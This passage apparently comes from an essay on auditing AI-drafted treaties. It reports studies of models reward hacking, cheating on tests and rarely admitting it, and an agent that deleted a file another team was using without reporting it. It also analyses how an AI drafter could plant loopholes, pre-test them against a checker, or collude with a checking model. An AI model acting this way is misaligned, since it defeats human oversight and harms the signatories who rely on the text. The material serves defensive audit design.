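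The parties can avoid the problem for constants that only need to be random. Each side picks a random number and publishes a hash of it. Once both hashes are public, both sides reveal their numbers, and the treaty uses a combination of the two. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, so one honest participant is enough, as long as the parties treat a refusal to reveal as a breach. This doesn't work for a number like 1,000, which the negotiators have to choose for a reason.

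### Hiding loopholes in volume

An AI system can write a treaty much faster than people can read it. Anthropic's cryptographic work gives some idea of the imbalance. Claude took a week to find a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Two researchers then needed almost a month to become confident that the attack was correct, even though they had no reason to think Claude was trying to mislead them.

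Suppose an interested drafter plants ten loopholes in a long text, and the auditors catch each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is:

> 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Even if the auditors do excellent work on every clause, they still have a 40% chance of signing a treaty with a planted loophole. To bring that chance below 5%, they would have to catch each loophole with a probability of about 99.5%. If they caught each one with a probability of only 80%, at least one would survive in 89% of cases. The programmers Kaufman and Murali tested caught only about half of the faulty assertions.

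Length also makes each loophole harder to catch, because readers get tired and skim. The human side can agree on a maximum length before drafting starts and refuse to consider a longer text. It can pay opponents to search for loopholes, but they will find a larger share of them in 50 lines than in 50,000.

A drafter can get a similar result without planting mistakes. It writes a first draft with honest mistakes, looks for them, and corrects only the ones that hurt it. The mistakes that remain are still honest ones, and nobody could find a plan to deceive in the drafting record. People do this too, often without meaning to, because they are more likely to notice mistakes that hurt them.

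### Do present models exploit the letter of a task?

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. An AI agent does this on a single task, and an AI party to a treaty would do the same on a larger scale with a loose clause, satisfying its wording but defeating its purpose.

Models do this even when they understand the intent. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models exploited bugs in the code that scored them, even though they showed that they knew users didn't want this and disavowed such strategies when asked. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models hacking exercises with clear rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos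 Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which the institute considers lower bounds. The models described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half the cases. Asking an AI drafter whether it has been fair would therefore be a poor test.

The newest models differ enormously. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public record of its tests in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the one for reward hacking, which puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The figures below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*:

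| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 11%, the lowest of any model, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The next lowest is Muse Spark 1.3, at 39%. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* found that small changes to the prompt also had a large effect in the four scenarios it used. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes helps.

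It is unclear whether cheating becomes more common as models improve. NIST warns that more capable models may get better at finding new ways to cheat. The UK institute found no clear link between capability and cheating among the five models it studied, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal.

These results are better evidence of a model's willingness to use a loophole than of its willingness to write one. The agents took shortcuts in tasks that other people had set, usually to finish or to score better. A self-interested drafter has to want something that lasts beyond the task and write terms that will benefit it after the treaty is signed. But using and writing loopholes both require the ability to see where a written rule departs from its purpose, and current models clearly have that ability.

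A high rate of cheating on tests is a good reason to keep a model away from drafting. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the same worry about higher-stakes settings. A low rate is much weaker evidence that a model can be trusted to draft. A system with goals of its own might behave perfectly on routine jobs, where cheating gains it little, but cheat on a treaty that will bind it for decades. The tests also count only the cheating that their graders can detect, and a drafter with a stake in the terms would choose loopholes that graders miss.

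### Why an AI party might draft honestly

The AI party gets nothing from a treaty that people refuse to sign. If it wants them to believe its promises, it has an incentive to write short clauses, explain every constant and point out ambiguities that hurt the human side. The strength of that incentive depends on what the auditors do when they find a loophole.

Suppose the treaty is worth V to the AI party, a surviving loophole would add G, and auditors catch a planted loophole with probability 0.95. If the auditors delete any loophole they find and keep the treaty, planting one gives the AI party V + 0.05G on average, which is always more than V. If they abandon the treaty instead, planting one gives 0.05(V + G), which is more than V only if G is more than 19 times V. Under this second rule, planting ten loopholes would almost certainly lead the auditors to abandon the treaty, because the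 chance that they miss all ten is about one in ten trillion.

But abandoning the treaty over a single loophole would punish honest drafters too. In the earlier example of 50 clauses, each with a 2% chance of an accidental loophole, the parties would lose the treaty about 62% of the time with the same auditors, even though nobody had tried to cheat. People may also need the treaty badly enough that the AI party doesn't believe they would walk away.

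Auditors can count how many mistakes help each side. If honest mistakes are equally likely to help either side, the chance that six in a row help the drafter is one in 64. This test catches a drafter that plants mistakes in its own favor, as well as one that corrects only the mistakes that hurt it. It doesn't show which of the two happened, and an AI party that expects the test can add a few harmless mistakes that favor the humans to hide the pattern.

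Human drafters can also write terms in their own interest, so keeping the AI party out of the drafting doesn't make the text neutral. People were responsible for Dual_EC_DRBG. A company that sells computing to the AI party would gain from a generous definition of "use", and one of its competitors would gain from a narrow limit. The human side as a whole could define consent so that a council member can withdraw it after the fact, and computing that the AI party had already used in good faith would become a breach. In the model with four readings, an adverse human drafter leaves the AI party with 0.2. A capable AI party would notice and might refuse to sign, or sign without intending to comply.

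It also leaves the human drafters' mistakes in place. An AI system could find many of these if it had a reason to report them. It does have a reason to report clauses that restrict it too much, which suggests that people should draft the limits on the AI party and the AI party should object where they go too far.

The reverse arrangement, in which the AI party drafts the promises that people make to it, is less safe. People have to notice when a clause requires more of them than they agreed to, and the AI party may write clauses whose full burden people discover only after signing.

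## Checking a draft against its prose by back-translation and test cases

Whoever drafts the formal text, the human side has to audit it with only the prose to compare it to. Since people judge formal text poorly, the audit should give them plain language and concrete cases wherever it can. For a single draft, it could go like this:

1. A model that has not seen the prose describes each clause and definition in plain language.
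2. Another model compares the description with the prose and lists the differences.
3. A third model turns the description back into logic, and a program called a solver searches for a case that the new formula and the draft treat differently.
4. People decide what the treaty should allow in such cases, and in others they think of themselves.
5. The auditors damage the text and the metering program on purpose, to see whether the damage shows.

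If the auditors find a fault, the drafter corrects the clause, which then goes through all five steps again.

### Describing the text without seeing the prose

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prose biases the simpler check, in which one model sees both the prose and the formal text and is asked whether they match. After reading "sort a list", the model looks for a specification of sorting and is inclined to find one, even if the formal text requires something else. Instructing it to ignore the prose may not help.

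Their tool, claimcheck, therefore separates reading from judging. One model reads only the formal text and writes down what it guarantees. A judge, which is another model, reads that description and the prose, but not the formal text. In one example, the prose asks for a method that removes the front element of an array *a* and returns the result as *c*. The formal text, in Dafny, requires:

> a[0..a.Length − 1] == c[..]

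A slice in Dafny stops just before its second index, so *c* contains everything except the last element. The description stated this, and the judge noticed that the method removes an element from the wrong end.

The researchers tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of prose and formal text: 1,296 in Lean, 920 in Isabelle (another proof assistant), 656 in Rocq and 362 in Dafny. Benchmarks of this kind usually mix correct pairs with copies edited to make them wrong, so a judge can score well just by spotting the edits. To prevent this, the researchers rewrote about a third of the formal texts in ways that kept their meaning, such as adding a double negation, and a good judge has to accept these rewrites.

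The scores below are the average of two percentages, the faithful texts a method accepts and the faulty ones it rejects:

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common faults | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, but the judge also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
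| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

claimcheck gains 8.2 to 9.8 points over the single call. Roughly half of that comes from the list, which claimcheck's judge also gets, and the remaining 4.2 to 6.0 points come from the two-step procedure. In a further test, the researchers removed the description and had the judge compare the prose with the formal text directly. That cost 2.8 to 6.0 points compared with the version in which the judge sees both.

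Hiding the prose from the first model matters most for catching faults. When the researchers let the model see it, the overall score fell by only 0.8 to 3.0 points, but the share of faulty texts caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. Missing a fault in a treaty is worse than raising a false alarm, because the fault can be a loophole and the false alarm only wastes time.

For the same reason, the overall score can be misleading. On Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of the faulty texts and the single call with the list caught 95.9%, but claimcheck scored higher overall because it raised far fewer false alarms. A treaty audit could run both methods and examine every clause that either one flags.

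Back-translation helps strong judges less. Amster and colleagues compared several judges using the version in which the judge also sees the formal text. GPT-5.6-luna gained 18.6 to 25.2 points over a single call. Gemini 3.7 Flash already scored 91.4 to 94.8 in a single call and gained 0.6 to 3.9 points, which put it within a point of the single call with the list. The researchers also cite an earlier study of Lean statements in which back-translation did clearly worse than direct comparison.

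An accurate description can still hide a fault if it repeats a misleading name. In the Texas experiment by Amrollahi and colleagues, the back-translations tended to copy term names from the logic. A model that reads *AIParty* will probably write "the AI party", even if the definition covers only exact copies of one program. Auditors can replace the names with neutral ones, such as *P1*, and ask for a description of every definition. The description of the narrow definition would then read "all programs whose fingerprint equals H", which a judge can compare with what the negotiators meant.

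### Translating the description back into logic

A solver can compare two formulas exactly, which no program can do for two passages of prose. To test whether formulas φ and ψ mean the same, it looks for a case that satisfies

> ¬(φ ↔ ψ)

where ¬ means "not" and ↔ means "if and only if". Such a case makes one formula true and the other false. If the solver proves that there is none, the formulas are equivalent.

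Suppose that, according to its description, the computing clause lets the AI party exceed 1,000 units on a day if every council member consents for that day. The model that turns this back into logic might add a requirement that consent come first, which isn't in the draft. The solver would then return a case in which the AI party uses 1,400 units before noon and the last member signs in the evening. The solver can't determine which formula is right, but the negotiators can use the case to decide whether consent must come first.

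Amrollahi and colleagues tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules. Without repairs, the two formulas agreed for 44.7% to 66.2% of the rules, depending on the model and the legal code. When they disagreed, a model examined the whole chain and identified the earliest step where the meaning had changed. The system then redid that step and the ones after it, up to three times. With Claude Opus 4.6 in every role, agreement rose to about 85% on both codes.

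GPT-5.2 diagnosed errors in its own chain poorly. It attributed them to the first translation 83% of the time on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules, mostly because its instructions told it to check the steps in order. When Claude did the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 did everything else, agreement reached 90.7% on traffic rules and 94.7% on wildlife rules. Every repair method failed on 26 rules. Many of these contained exceptions, or limits that depended on something else, and the computing clause has both.

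Agreement is weaker evidence of faithfulness than these figures suggest. If the draft leaves out a condition, an accurate description leaves it out too, and an accurate translation of that description reproduces the faulty draft, so the solver finds no difference. About 16% of the rules that passed still showed signs of changed meaning, although the language model that measured this is unreliable on legal text.

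The round trip is a better test of the description. If a model can rebuild the draft from the plain-language account alone, the account that signatories rely on probably contains every condition in the draft. But that model must not have seen the draft. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026), one model wrote a formal rule from clinical trial criteria and another wrote a program that had to match it. In an early version, both received the same list of extracted facts, and the program passed at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents because the models had no chance to interpret the criteria differently. In a later version, each model read the source itself, but one passed by having its program call the other's rule.

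A person should also approve every automatic repair to the treaty text, because the repair system is designed to make two formulas agree, not to capture what the negotiators meant. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), an expert checked 30 automatic edits to a software specification and found that five introduced false statements.

### Asking people about cases

A council member who can't read the formula can still say whether the AI party should be allowed to use 1,400 units before the last signature arrives. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) built TiCoder, a system that asks programmers this kind of question. A model generates several candidate programs and a set of test cases from a programmer's request. TiCoder runs every case on every candidate, picks one case and asks the programmer whether the result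 is right, wrong or undefined. It then discards the candidates that conflict with the answer.

To choose a case, TiCoder divides the candidates into those that pass and those that fail, and scores the case by

> size of the smaller group ÷ size of the larger group

With eight candidates, a four–four split scores 1, and either answer eliminates four. A seven–one split scores 1/7 and may eliminate only one.

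In a study with 15 programmers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written programs they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. In simulations where a reference program answered the questions, asking up to five questions raised the share of correct programs by about 46 percentage points. The models were much weaker than today's, so the gains may be smaller now, but the way of choosing questions still applies. For a treaty, the candidates could be the draft, the version rebuilt from its description and deliberately altered versions. An answer of "undefined" would show that the prose doesn't settle the case, so the negotiators have to settle it.

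Liu and colleagues end their method with a similar question. Their tool, Monty, compares the back-translation with the prose clause by clause, eight times, and averages the scores. If two plausible translations remain, it looks for an input on which they differ and asks the user about it. With a fairly small model, 91.6% of the translations Monty returned were right, compared with 75% when the researchers took the model's first answer. On assertions the researchers had made wrong on purpose, the figure was only 22.7%, partly because models tend to write something sensible instead of what the prose says. A model describing a strange treaty clause might correct it in the same way.

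Auditors should also have to support each objection with a test case. The reviewer in *AuXSpec* could record an error only with a test case that exposed it, a written explanation and a corrected file that passed the tests. This requirement keeps out vague suspicions and gives the drafter something specific to answer. The error rate in that study was 9.7% for easy problems and 5.5% for hard ones, so auditors shouldn't skim clauses that look simple.

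### Damaging the text and the program on purpose

A list of cases shows little if a bad text would pass it too. Lahiri describes a way to test this. The text should accept every case on the list, and it should reject the case after someone changes a correct result into a wrong one. For the computing clause, an allowed case might be that all seven members sign a consent for Monday and the AI party uses 1,200 units that day. The auditors then change one detail at a time:

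- Only six members sign.
- All seven sign, but for Sunday.
- One of the seven signatures belongs to a former member.

If the text still accepts any of these, it is too loose. In Lahiri's evaluation, an automated version of this test found five specifications with errors that human labelling had missed.

Auditors can also test a specification by deliberately adding faults to the program. In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) made small changes to 794 Dafny programs, such as deleting a statement or replacing + with −, and checked whether each changed program still met its specification. If it did, the specification might be too weak to forbid the fault. They examined 284 of the programs that still met their specifications by hand and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code.

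Many damaged programs that still comply with the clause are false alarms. If the auditors change ≤ to < in the metering program, it rejects the thousandth unit but still complies, so the change doesn't expose a loophole. If they delete the check on the date of each signature and the program still complies, the clause has a loophole. In Lean, somebody also has to prove that the damaged program complies. The AI party shouldn't write this proof, because it could hide a loophole by failing to find one.

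### When the council has no members

A specification passes vacuously if part of it makes no difference to whether it holds. For example, "Every request is eventually granted" is true of a chip that never receives requests. Hardware engineers who began checking for vacuous passes found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem.

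To test whether consent makes a difference in the computing clause, the auditors replace it with "false", as if nobody could ever consent:

> use(d) ≤ 1000 ∨ (∀m ∈ Council. false)

They then ask the solver for a day on which this holds although use is above 1,000. If unanimous consent were the only way past the limit, there would be no such day. But the solver finds one:

> Council = ∅, use(d) = 50,000

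The sign ∅ means a set with no members. The one-line clause has the empty-council fault because any statement about "every member" is true of a council with no members. Both the original clause and the altered one therefore allow unlimited use when the council is empty.

A council could become empty if all its members resigned or their terms expired together. A software fault might also return an empty list of members, and the AI party might be able to cause such a fault. Requiring at least five members fixes the problem, because "false" then fails for each of them and the solver finds no such day. But if the text stores the council as a list and counts the entries, the same person entered five times would count as five members. The vacuity check would not find that error, but a test case with a repeated name would.

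Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues show in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* how to check a text before any program exists. They call a text inherently vacuous if some part of it can be replaced by anything without changing the text's meaning. Suppose a treaty says that the AI party will eventually report its usage whenever the data centre is busy, and also whenever it is not busy. The condition "busy" has no effect, so either the drafter wrote a simple duty in a complicated way or one of the two clauses should have said something else.

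The computing clause passes this check even without a minimum council size, because consent matters whenever the council has members. Auditors therefore also have to ask about particular situations, such as an empty council, a day with no requests or a meter that is switched off.

Most of these methods have been tested only on small, self-contained functions. Lahiri's 2026 research agenda lists seven open problems:

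- moving from benchmark problems to real systems
- specifying changes so that they fit with existing specifications
- choosing which questions are worth a user's time
- measuring the quality of a specification automatically
- handling rich logic, including quantifiers
- designing better ways for people and AI systems to write specifications together
- fitting specifications into programmers' normal work

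A treaty would run into several of these problems at once. Amendments must fit the existing text, council members will answer only a limited number of questions, and even the computing clause contains two quantifiers.

### The numbers for a treaty of 500 clauses

Suppose a treaty has 500 clauses and ten are faulty. On Dafny, claimcheck judged 94.5% of faulty texts and 91.7% of faithful ones correctly. At those rates, the average result would be:

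| | Faulty clauses | Faithful clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 490 |
| Disputed | 9.45 | 40.7 |
| Accepted | 0.55 | 449.3 |

On average, the check misses about half a fault and raises about 41 false alarms. If it catches each fault independently, it has about a 43% chance (1 − 0.945¹⁰) of missing at least one. At its rates on Lean, it would miss an average of 1.2 faults and raise about 62 false alarms.

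People would have about 50 disputed clauses to review instead of 500, but only about ten of them would be faulty, and after repeated false alarms reviewers may start approving clauses without checking them properly. If they recognized only 49% of the real faults, like the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study, they would miss about five of the ten. They should do better than that because claimcheck also names the suspected difference, but nobody has measured how much better.

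Besides reviewing the disputes, people have to decide the cases that the prose leaves open, approve repairs, and confirm that basic terms match the world, for instance that the meter covers every processor.

### Faults designed to pass

The faults in claimcheck's benchmark were made by fixed rules, such as negating a statement or changing a number. The Dafny texts were contracts for short textbook programs. In Isabelle, 92% of the faulty texts just negated the right statement, which is the easiest fault to catch. A drafter with a stake in the treaty would avoid faults like these.

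The drafter could also test its loopholes in advance. If claimcheck misses 5.5% of faults, and the misses are independent, a drafter that tries 53 different loopholes on its own copy of claimcheck has a 95% chance of finding at least one that gets through. It can repeat this for every loophole it wants, and the final draft will contain only faults that the checker misses. The human side can make this harder by choosing the checker's models and instructions after the drafter has submitted the text, but a capable drafter may be able to guess what most models overlook.

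Both claimcheck and the Texas experiment examined one text at a time, which can miss loopholes that depend on several clauses. Suppose one definition says that a new day begins whenever the meter restarts, and a clause 100 pages later lets the AI party restart the meter for maintenance. Each may look reasonable when described separately, but together they let the AI party start a new day as often as it likes. Auditors should also request a description of everything that can affect a limit, and have opponents search the whole text for loopholes.

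### If the checking model shares the drafter's interests

A checking model might try to help the AI party, for instance because it is a copy of that party. Hiding the prose from such a model gives little protection. If the formula includes a limit of 1,000 and a council, the model can guess what the negotiators intended and describe that instead of what the formula means.

The round trip can expose a false description if the model that rebuilds the formula is honest. Suppose the draft's limit covers only one fingerprint, but it is described as covering every program working for the AI party. An honest model would write the broader definition, and the solver would find a program that one formula covers and the other doesn't. If both models favour the AI party, the second can guess the narrow definition and restore it. A biased judge is easier to replace, because the description and the prose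 are both in ordinary language, so people can compare them themselves.

The human side could instead use older, weaker models that it has more reason to trust. claimcheck used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write the descriptions for its main results. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, using Gemini for the descriptions too changed the scores by at most 1.1 points. The two-step method helped weaker judges most, raising their scores by up to 27 points. However, these results are for short texts, and a weak model may misdescribe a complicated definition without intending to deceive.

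Auditors can test any checker by planting faults in copies of the treaty. A checker that does as well as claimcheck did on Dafny should find about 47 of 50 planted faults. If it finds far fewer, the auditors have a reason to replace it. A high count is less informative, because a biased checker that can tell the planted faults from the drafter's could report only the planted ones. The planted faults should therefore resemble loopholes that would benefit the AI party.

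## Comparing several independent formalizations

The checks described so far look for faults in a single draft. The human side can also ask several teams to formalize the same prose separately and use a solver to compare the results. If two versions differ in meaning, at least one team made a mistake or the prose is ambiguous. The human side can discover this without knowing the correct formalization in advance.

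### The day-boundary fault

Before the teams start, the negotiators agree on a list of basic terms, so that *use* means the same quantity in every version. For each clause, the solver then searches for a case that one version allows and another forbids. The negotiators decide whether that case should be allowed, the teams revise their texts, and the solver runs again until it can prove the versions equivalent.

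Take the computing clause without the exception for consent, and let u(t) be the number of units the AI party uses in minute t. As noted earlier, "a day" can mean a calendar date or any period of 24 hours (1,440 minutes). If two teams choose different readings, they write:

> Team A: ∀d. (the sum of u(t) over the minutes of date d) ≤ 1000
>
> Team B: ∀s. u(s) + u(s + 1) + … + u(s + 1439) ≤ 1000

The solver returns a case in which the AI party uses 1,000 units at 23:59 on Monday and another 1,000 at 00:00 on Tuesday. Team A's text allows this and Team B's forbids it. Team A's text is the looser of the two because every calendar day is itself a 24-hour period, so it allows everything that Team B's text allows.

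The negotiators can settle this without reading either formula. If the limit is meant to keep the electricity bill down, two bursts around midnight may be harmless. If it is meant to stop the AI party from running any job that needs 2,000 units at once, Team A's reading defeats that purpose. As Liu and colleagues note, an ambiguous sentence may not correspond to any single formal meaning, so somebody has to choose one.

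When the teams add consent, the solver finds another difference. Team A can require consent for a date, but Team B's periods usually span two dates. If the AI party uses 1,200 units between Monday noon and Tuesday noon, it's unclear from the prose whether consent for Monday is enough.

Without an agreed list of terms, the solver has little to compare. For example, *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) prints four AI formalizations of one question comparing Genghis Khan with Julius Caesar. They use four different sets of names and add different facts. In one, Genghis Khan's number is at least 1,000,000 and Caesar's is at most 500,000, while in another the numbers are 16 and 1.

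But the comparison can't test anything that all the teams are given. If the negotiators hand every team the narrow definition of *AIParty*, which covers only exact copies of one model, all the teams will use it and the solver will report no difference. So separate teams should write the definitions too, and compare them before anyone starts on the clauses.

### When a solver can decide

Whether a program can always determine if two texts are equivalent depends on what they contain:

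| What the texts contain | Can a program always decide? |
|---|---|
| "And", "or" and "not" applied to a fixed list of facts | Yes, though long texts may take too long |
| Whole numbers that are added and compared | Yes |
| "Always" and "until" in linear temporal logic | Yes |
| Real numbers that are multiplied together | Yes, but often very slowly |
| Whole numbers that are multiplied together | No |
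| Unrestricted use of "every" and "some" | No. A search will eventually prove equivalent texts equivalent, but may run forever on others |
| Claims about what any given program will do | No |

Formalizations of the computing clause are easy to compare if the teams set a maximum council size and compare a fixed number of days, because the clause then needs only addition and a finite list of signatures. The comparison is harder if a team defines *use* as an unknown number of processors multiplied by an unknown number of operations.

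A solver can therefore give three answers: the texts are equivalent, they differ in a specific case, or unknown. *FOL-Proof* (2026), which checks AI translations into logic, abstains when its search is inconclusive, so that a timeout doesn't count as a disagreement. A treaty audit shouldn't count it as agreement either. Somebody can still try to prove the equivalence in Lean. Even the AI party could supply that proof, because the human side chooses both texts and a checker verifies the result. If the AI party fails to find a proof, however, that is little evidence that the texts differ.

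Running both formalizations on a few questions can't replace testing whether they are equivalent, because texts with different meanings can give the same answers. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example in which changing > to < changes the meaning of a formula, but the solver still reports that some case satisfies it. Similarly, a daily maximum of 1,000 units and a daily minimum of 1,000 units both allow the AI party to use exactly 1,000.

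### What agreement is worth

Suppose three teams each misread 10% of clauses, and each misreading is equally likely to be any of five wrong readings. If the teams err independently, the chance that all three choose the same wrong reading is:

> 0.1³ × (1/5)² = 0.00004

That is one clause in 25,000. But suppose also that 5% of clauses are worded in a way that misleads everyone alike. The chance becomes:

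> 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00004 ≈ 0.05

or about one clause in 20. In a treaty of 500 clauses, the teams would agree on an average of 0.02 wrong clauses in the first case and 25 in the second. A fourth team would make the first figure 50 times smaller and leave the second almost unchanged.

The comparison also creates work for the negotiators. Even if the teams' errors were independent, 27% of the clauses would be misread by at least one of the three teams, leaving about 135 disputes to settle.

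### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

N-version programming, which dates from 1978, relies on separate teams making independent errors. Several teams write the same program, all the versions run on the same input, and the majority decides the output. This was expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models have made programs cheap to write.

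Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

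The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by testing whether the angle at one of the points is 0° or 180°, but more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others. Programs from the two universities also had faults in common.

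Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. The original paper concedes that the programs were short and the result might not hold for other problems. The count also includes tests on which two programs failed in different ways, and a comparison of formal texts would catch such differences. On the other hand, the researchers had already removed ambiguities that an earlier experiment exposed in the specification. Treaty prose would probably contain more ambiguities, and each one could mislead several teams.

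Small changes in working conditions probably wouldn't do much to reduce shared errors, since Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would have little effect on the faults they share. Auditors also can't easily show that their teams are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish independence at the very low failure rates that critical software needs. To be 95% confident that three teams share an error in fewer than one clause in 25,000, auditors would have to test them on about 75,000 clauses of known meaning and find no shared error.

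### Language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
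| Helm, from Stanford | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, but models from different companies sometimes shared them too. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even after the researchers accounted for company and design.

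Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

> similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The score rose with accuracy, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers. They also had nine models mark other models' answers. After adjusting for the accuracy of the models being marked, all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. An AI auditor may therefore overlook errors it would have made itself.

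Both studies used models that are now old, but newer evidence from law is no more reassuring. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

On 98.4% of those questions, however, at least one of the 15 models was right. A majority vote discards a correct minority answer. If people had instead examined every question on which the models disagreed, a unanimous wrong answer could have escaped review on at most 1.6% of them. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that runs two programs and responds to any disagreement by turning the signals red. A treaty audit should likewise send a clause to the negotiators even if only one team out of five dissents.

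### Two languages for one specification

Dai and colleagues tried to make a model's errors less alike by having it formalize the same prose in two specially built languages. They call such languages contrapuntal, after music in which independent melodies combine.

One task in their study, HumanEval/135, asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the answer is 1, counting from zero. The model Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 specifications for this task. Eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 even when the list contains a drop. Only five were correct, and the rest were wrong in various other ways or unusable. A vote would therefore choose the wrong specification, and a faulty program that returns −1 for the list above would pass. Suppose a treaty requires the AI party to report the last day on which it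 broke a limit, or "none" if it never did. A formalization of that clause could have the same fault, which would let the AI party report "none" even after breaking the limit.

The method builds the two languages separately for each task:

1. The model writes ten specifications in ordinary logic, some of which may be wrong. The researchers call these seeds.
2. An algorithm treats each seed as a tree, with connectives such as "or" at the branching points, and cuts it into fragments. Each fragment becomes a word in the first language.
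3. The algorithm cuts the same seeds in other places to make words for the second language. A solver chooses the cuts so that each seed has a differently shaped tree in each language.
4. The model writes ten specifications in each language. The system accepts one only if the solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

For the computing clause, the first language could have a single word for "use is within the limit, or …", with a blank for the rest. The second could have separate words for "or" and "use is within the limit":

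> First language: WithinLimitOr(AllConsent)
>
> Second language: Or(WithinLimit, AllConsent)

One tree has two parts and the other has three, so the model can't translate word for word and has to work out how to express the clause separately in each language. Both languages can express every seed, so a correct text in one has a counterpart in the other. For HumanEval/135, the texts in both languages included the fragment that rules out −1 when there is a drop, and the system accepted the correct specification.

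The researchers tested the method on two sets of programming problems, the fairly easy HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench, using GPT-5.4 mini and two settings of Qwen3.6-Flash. The table averages results across the three model setups. "Correct" is the share of accepted specifications that passed every test, and "covered" is the share of tasks for which the method accepted any specification. The round trip is the method of Amrollahi and colleagues.

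| Method | HumanEval+: correct | HumanEval+: covered | LiveCodeBench: correct | LiveCodeBench: covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 31.7% | – | 18.7% | – |
| Round trip | 49.3% | 64.6% | 28.2% | 52.0% |
| Majority class | 52.4% | 73.3% | 42.7% | 48.8% |
| Contrapuntal languages | 60.3% | 29.8% | 56.6% | 8.8% |

The gain in correctness comes with a large loss of coverage. Some of that loss is desirable, because the seeds included a correct specification for only 39.2% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13.0% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. The other methods accepted texts for far more tasks than that, so many of those texts must have been wrong. Among accepted texts that allowed all the correct outputs, the contrapuntal ones also caught more faulty programs. On HumanEval+ they rejected 98.6% of them, while the best other method rejected 92.8%. The gap was wider on LiveCodeBench, at 96.2% against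 78.3%.

Still, about four in ten accepted texts were wrong. Using two languages reduced shared errors only modestly. On HumanEval+, when two specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time if both were in ordinary logic and 21.9% of the time if they were in different languages. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 10.1% and 5.7%. The specifications in both languages come from the same seeds, and in most cases where the method accepted a wrong text, none of the seeds had been right. Larger models would probably write better seeds, but the study didn't test any.

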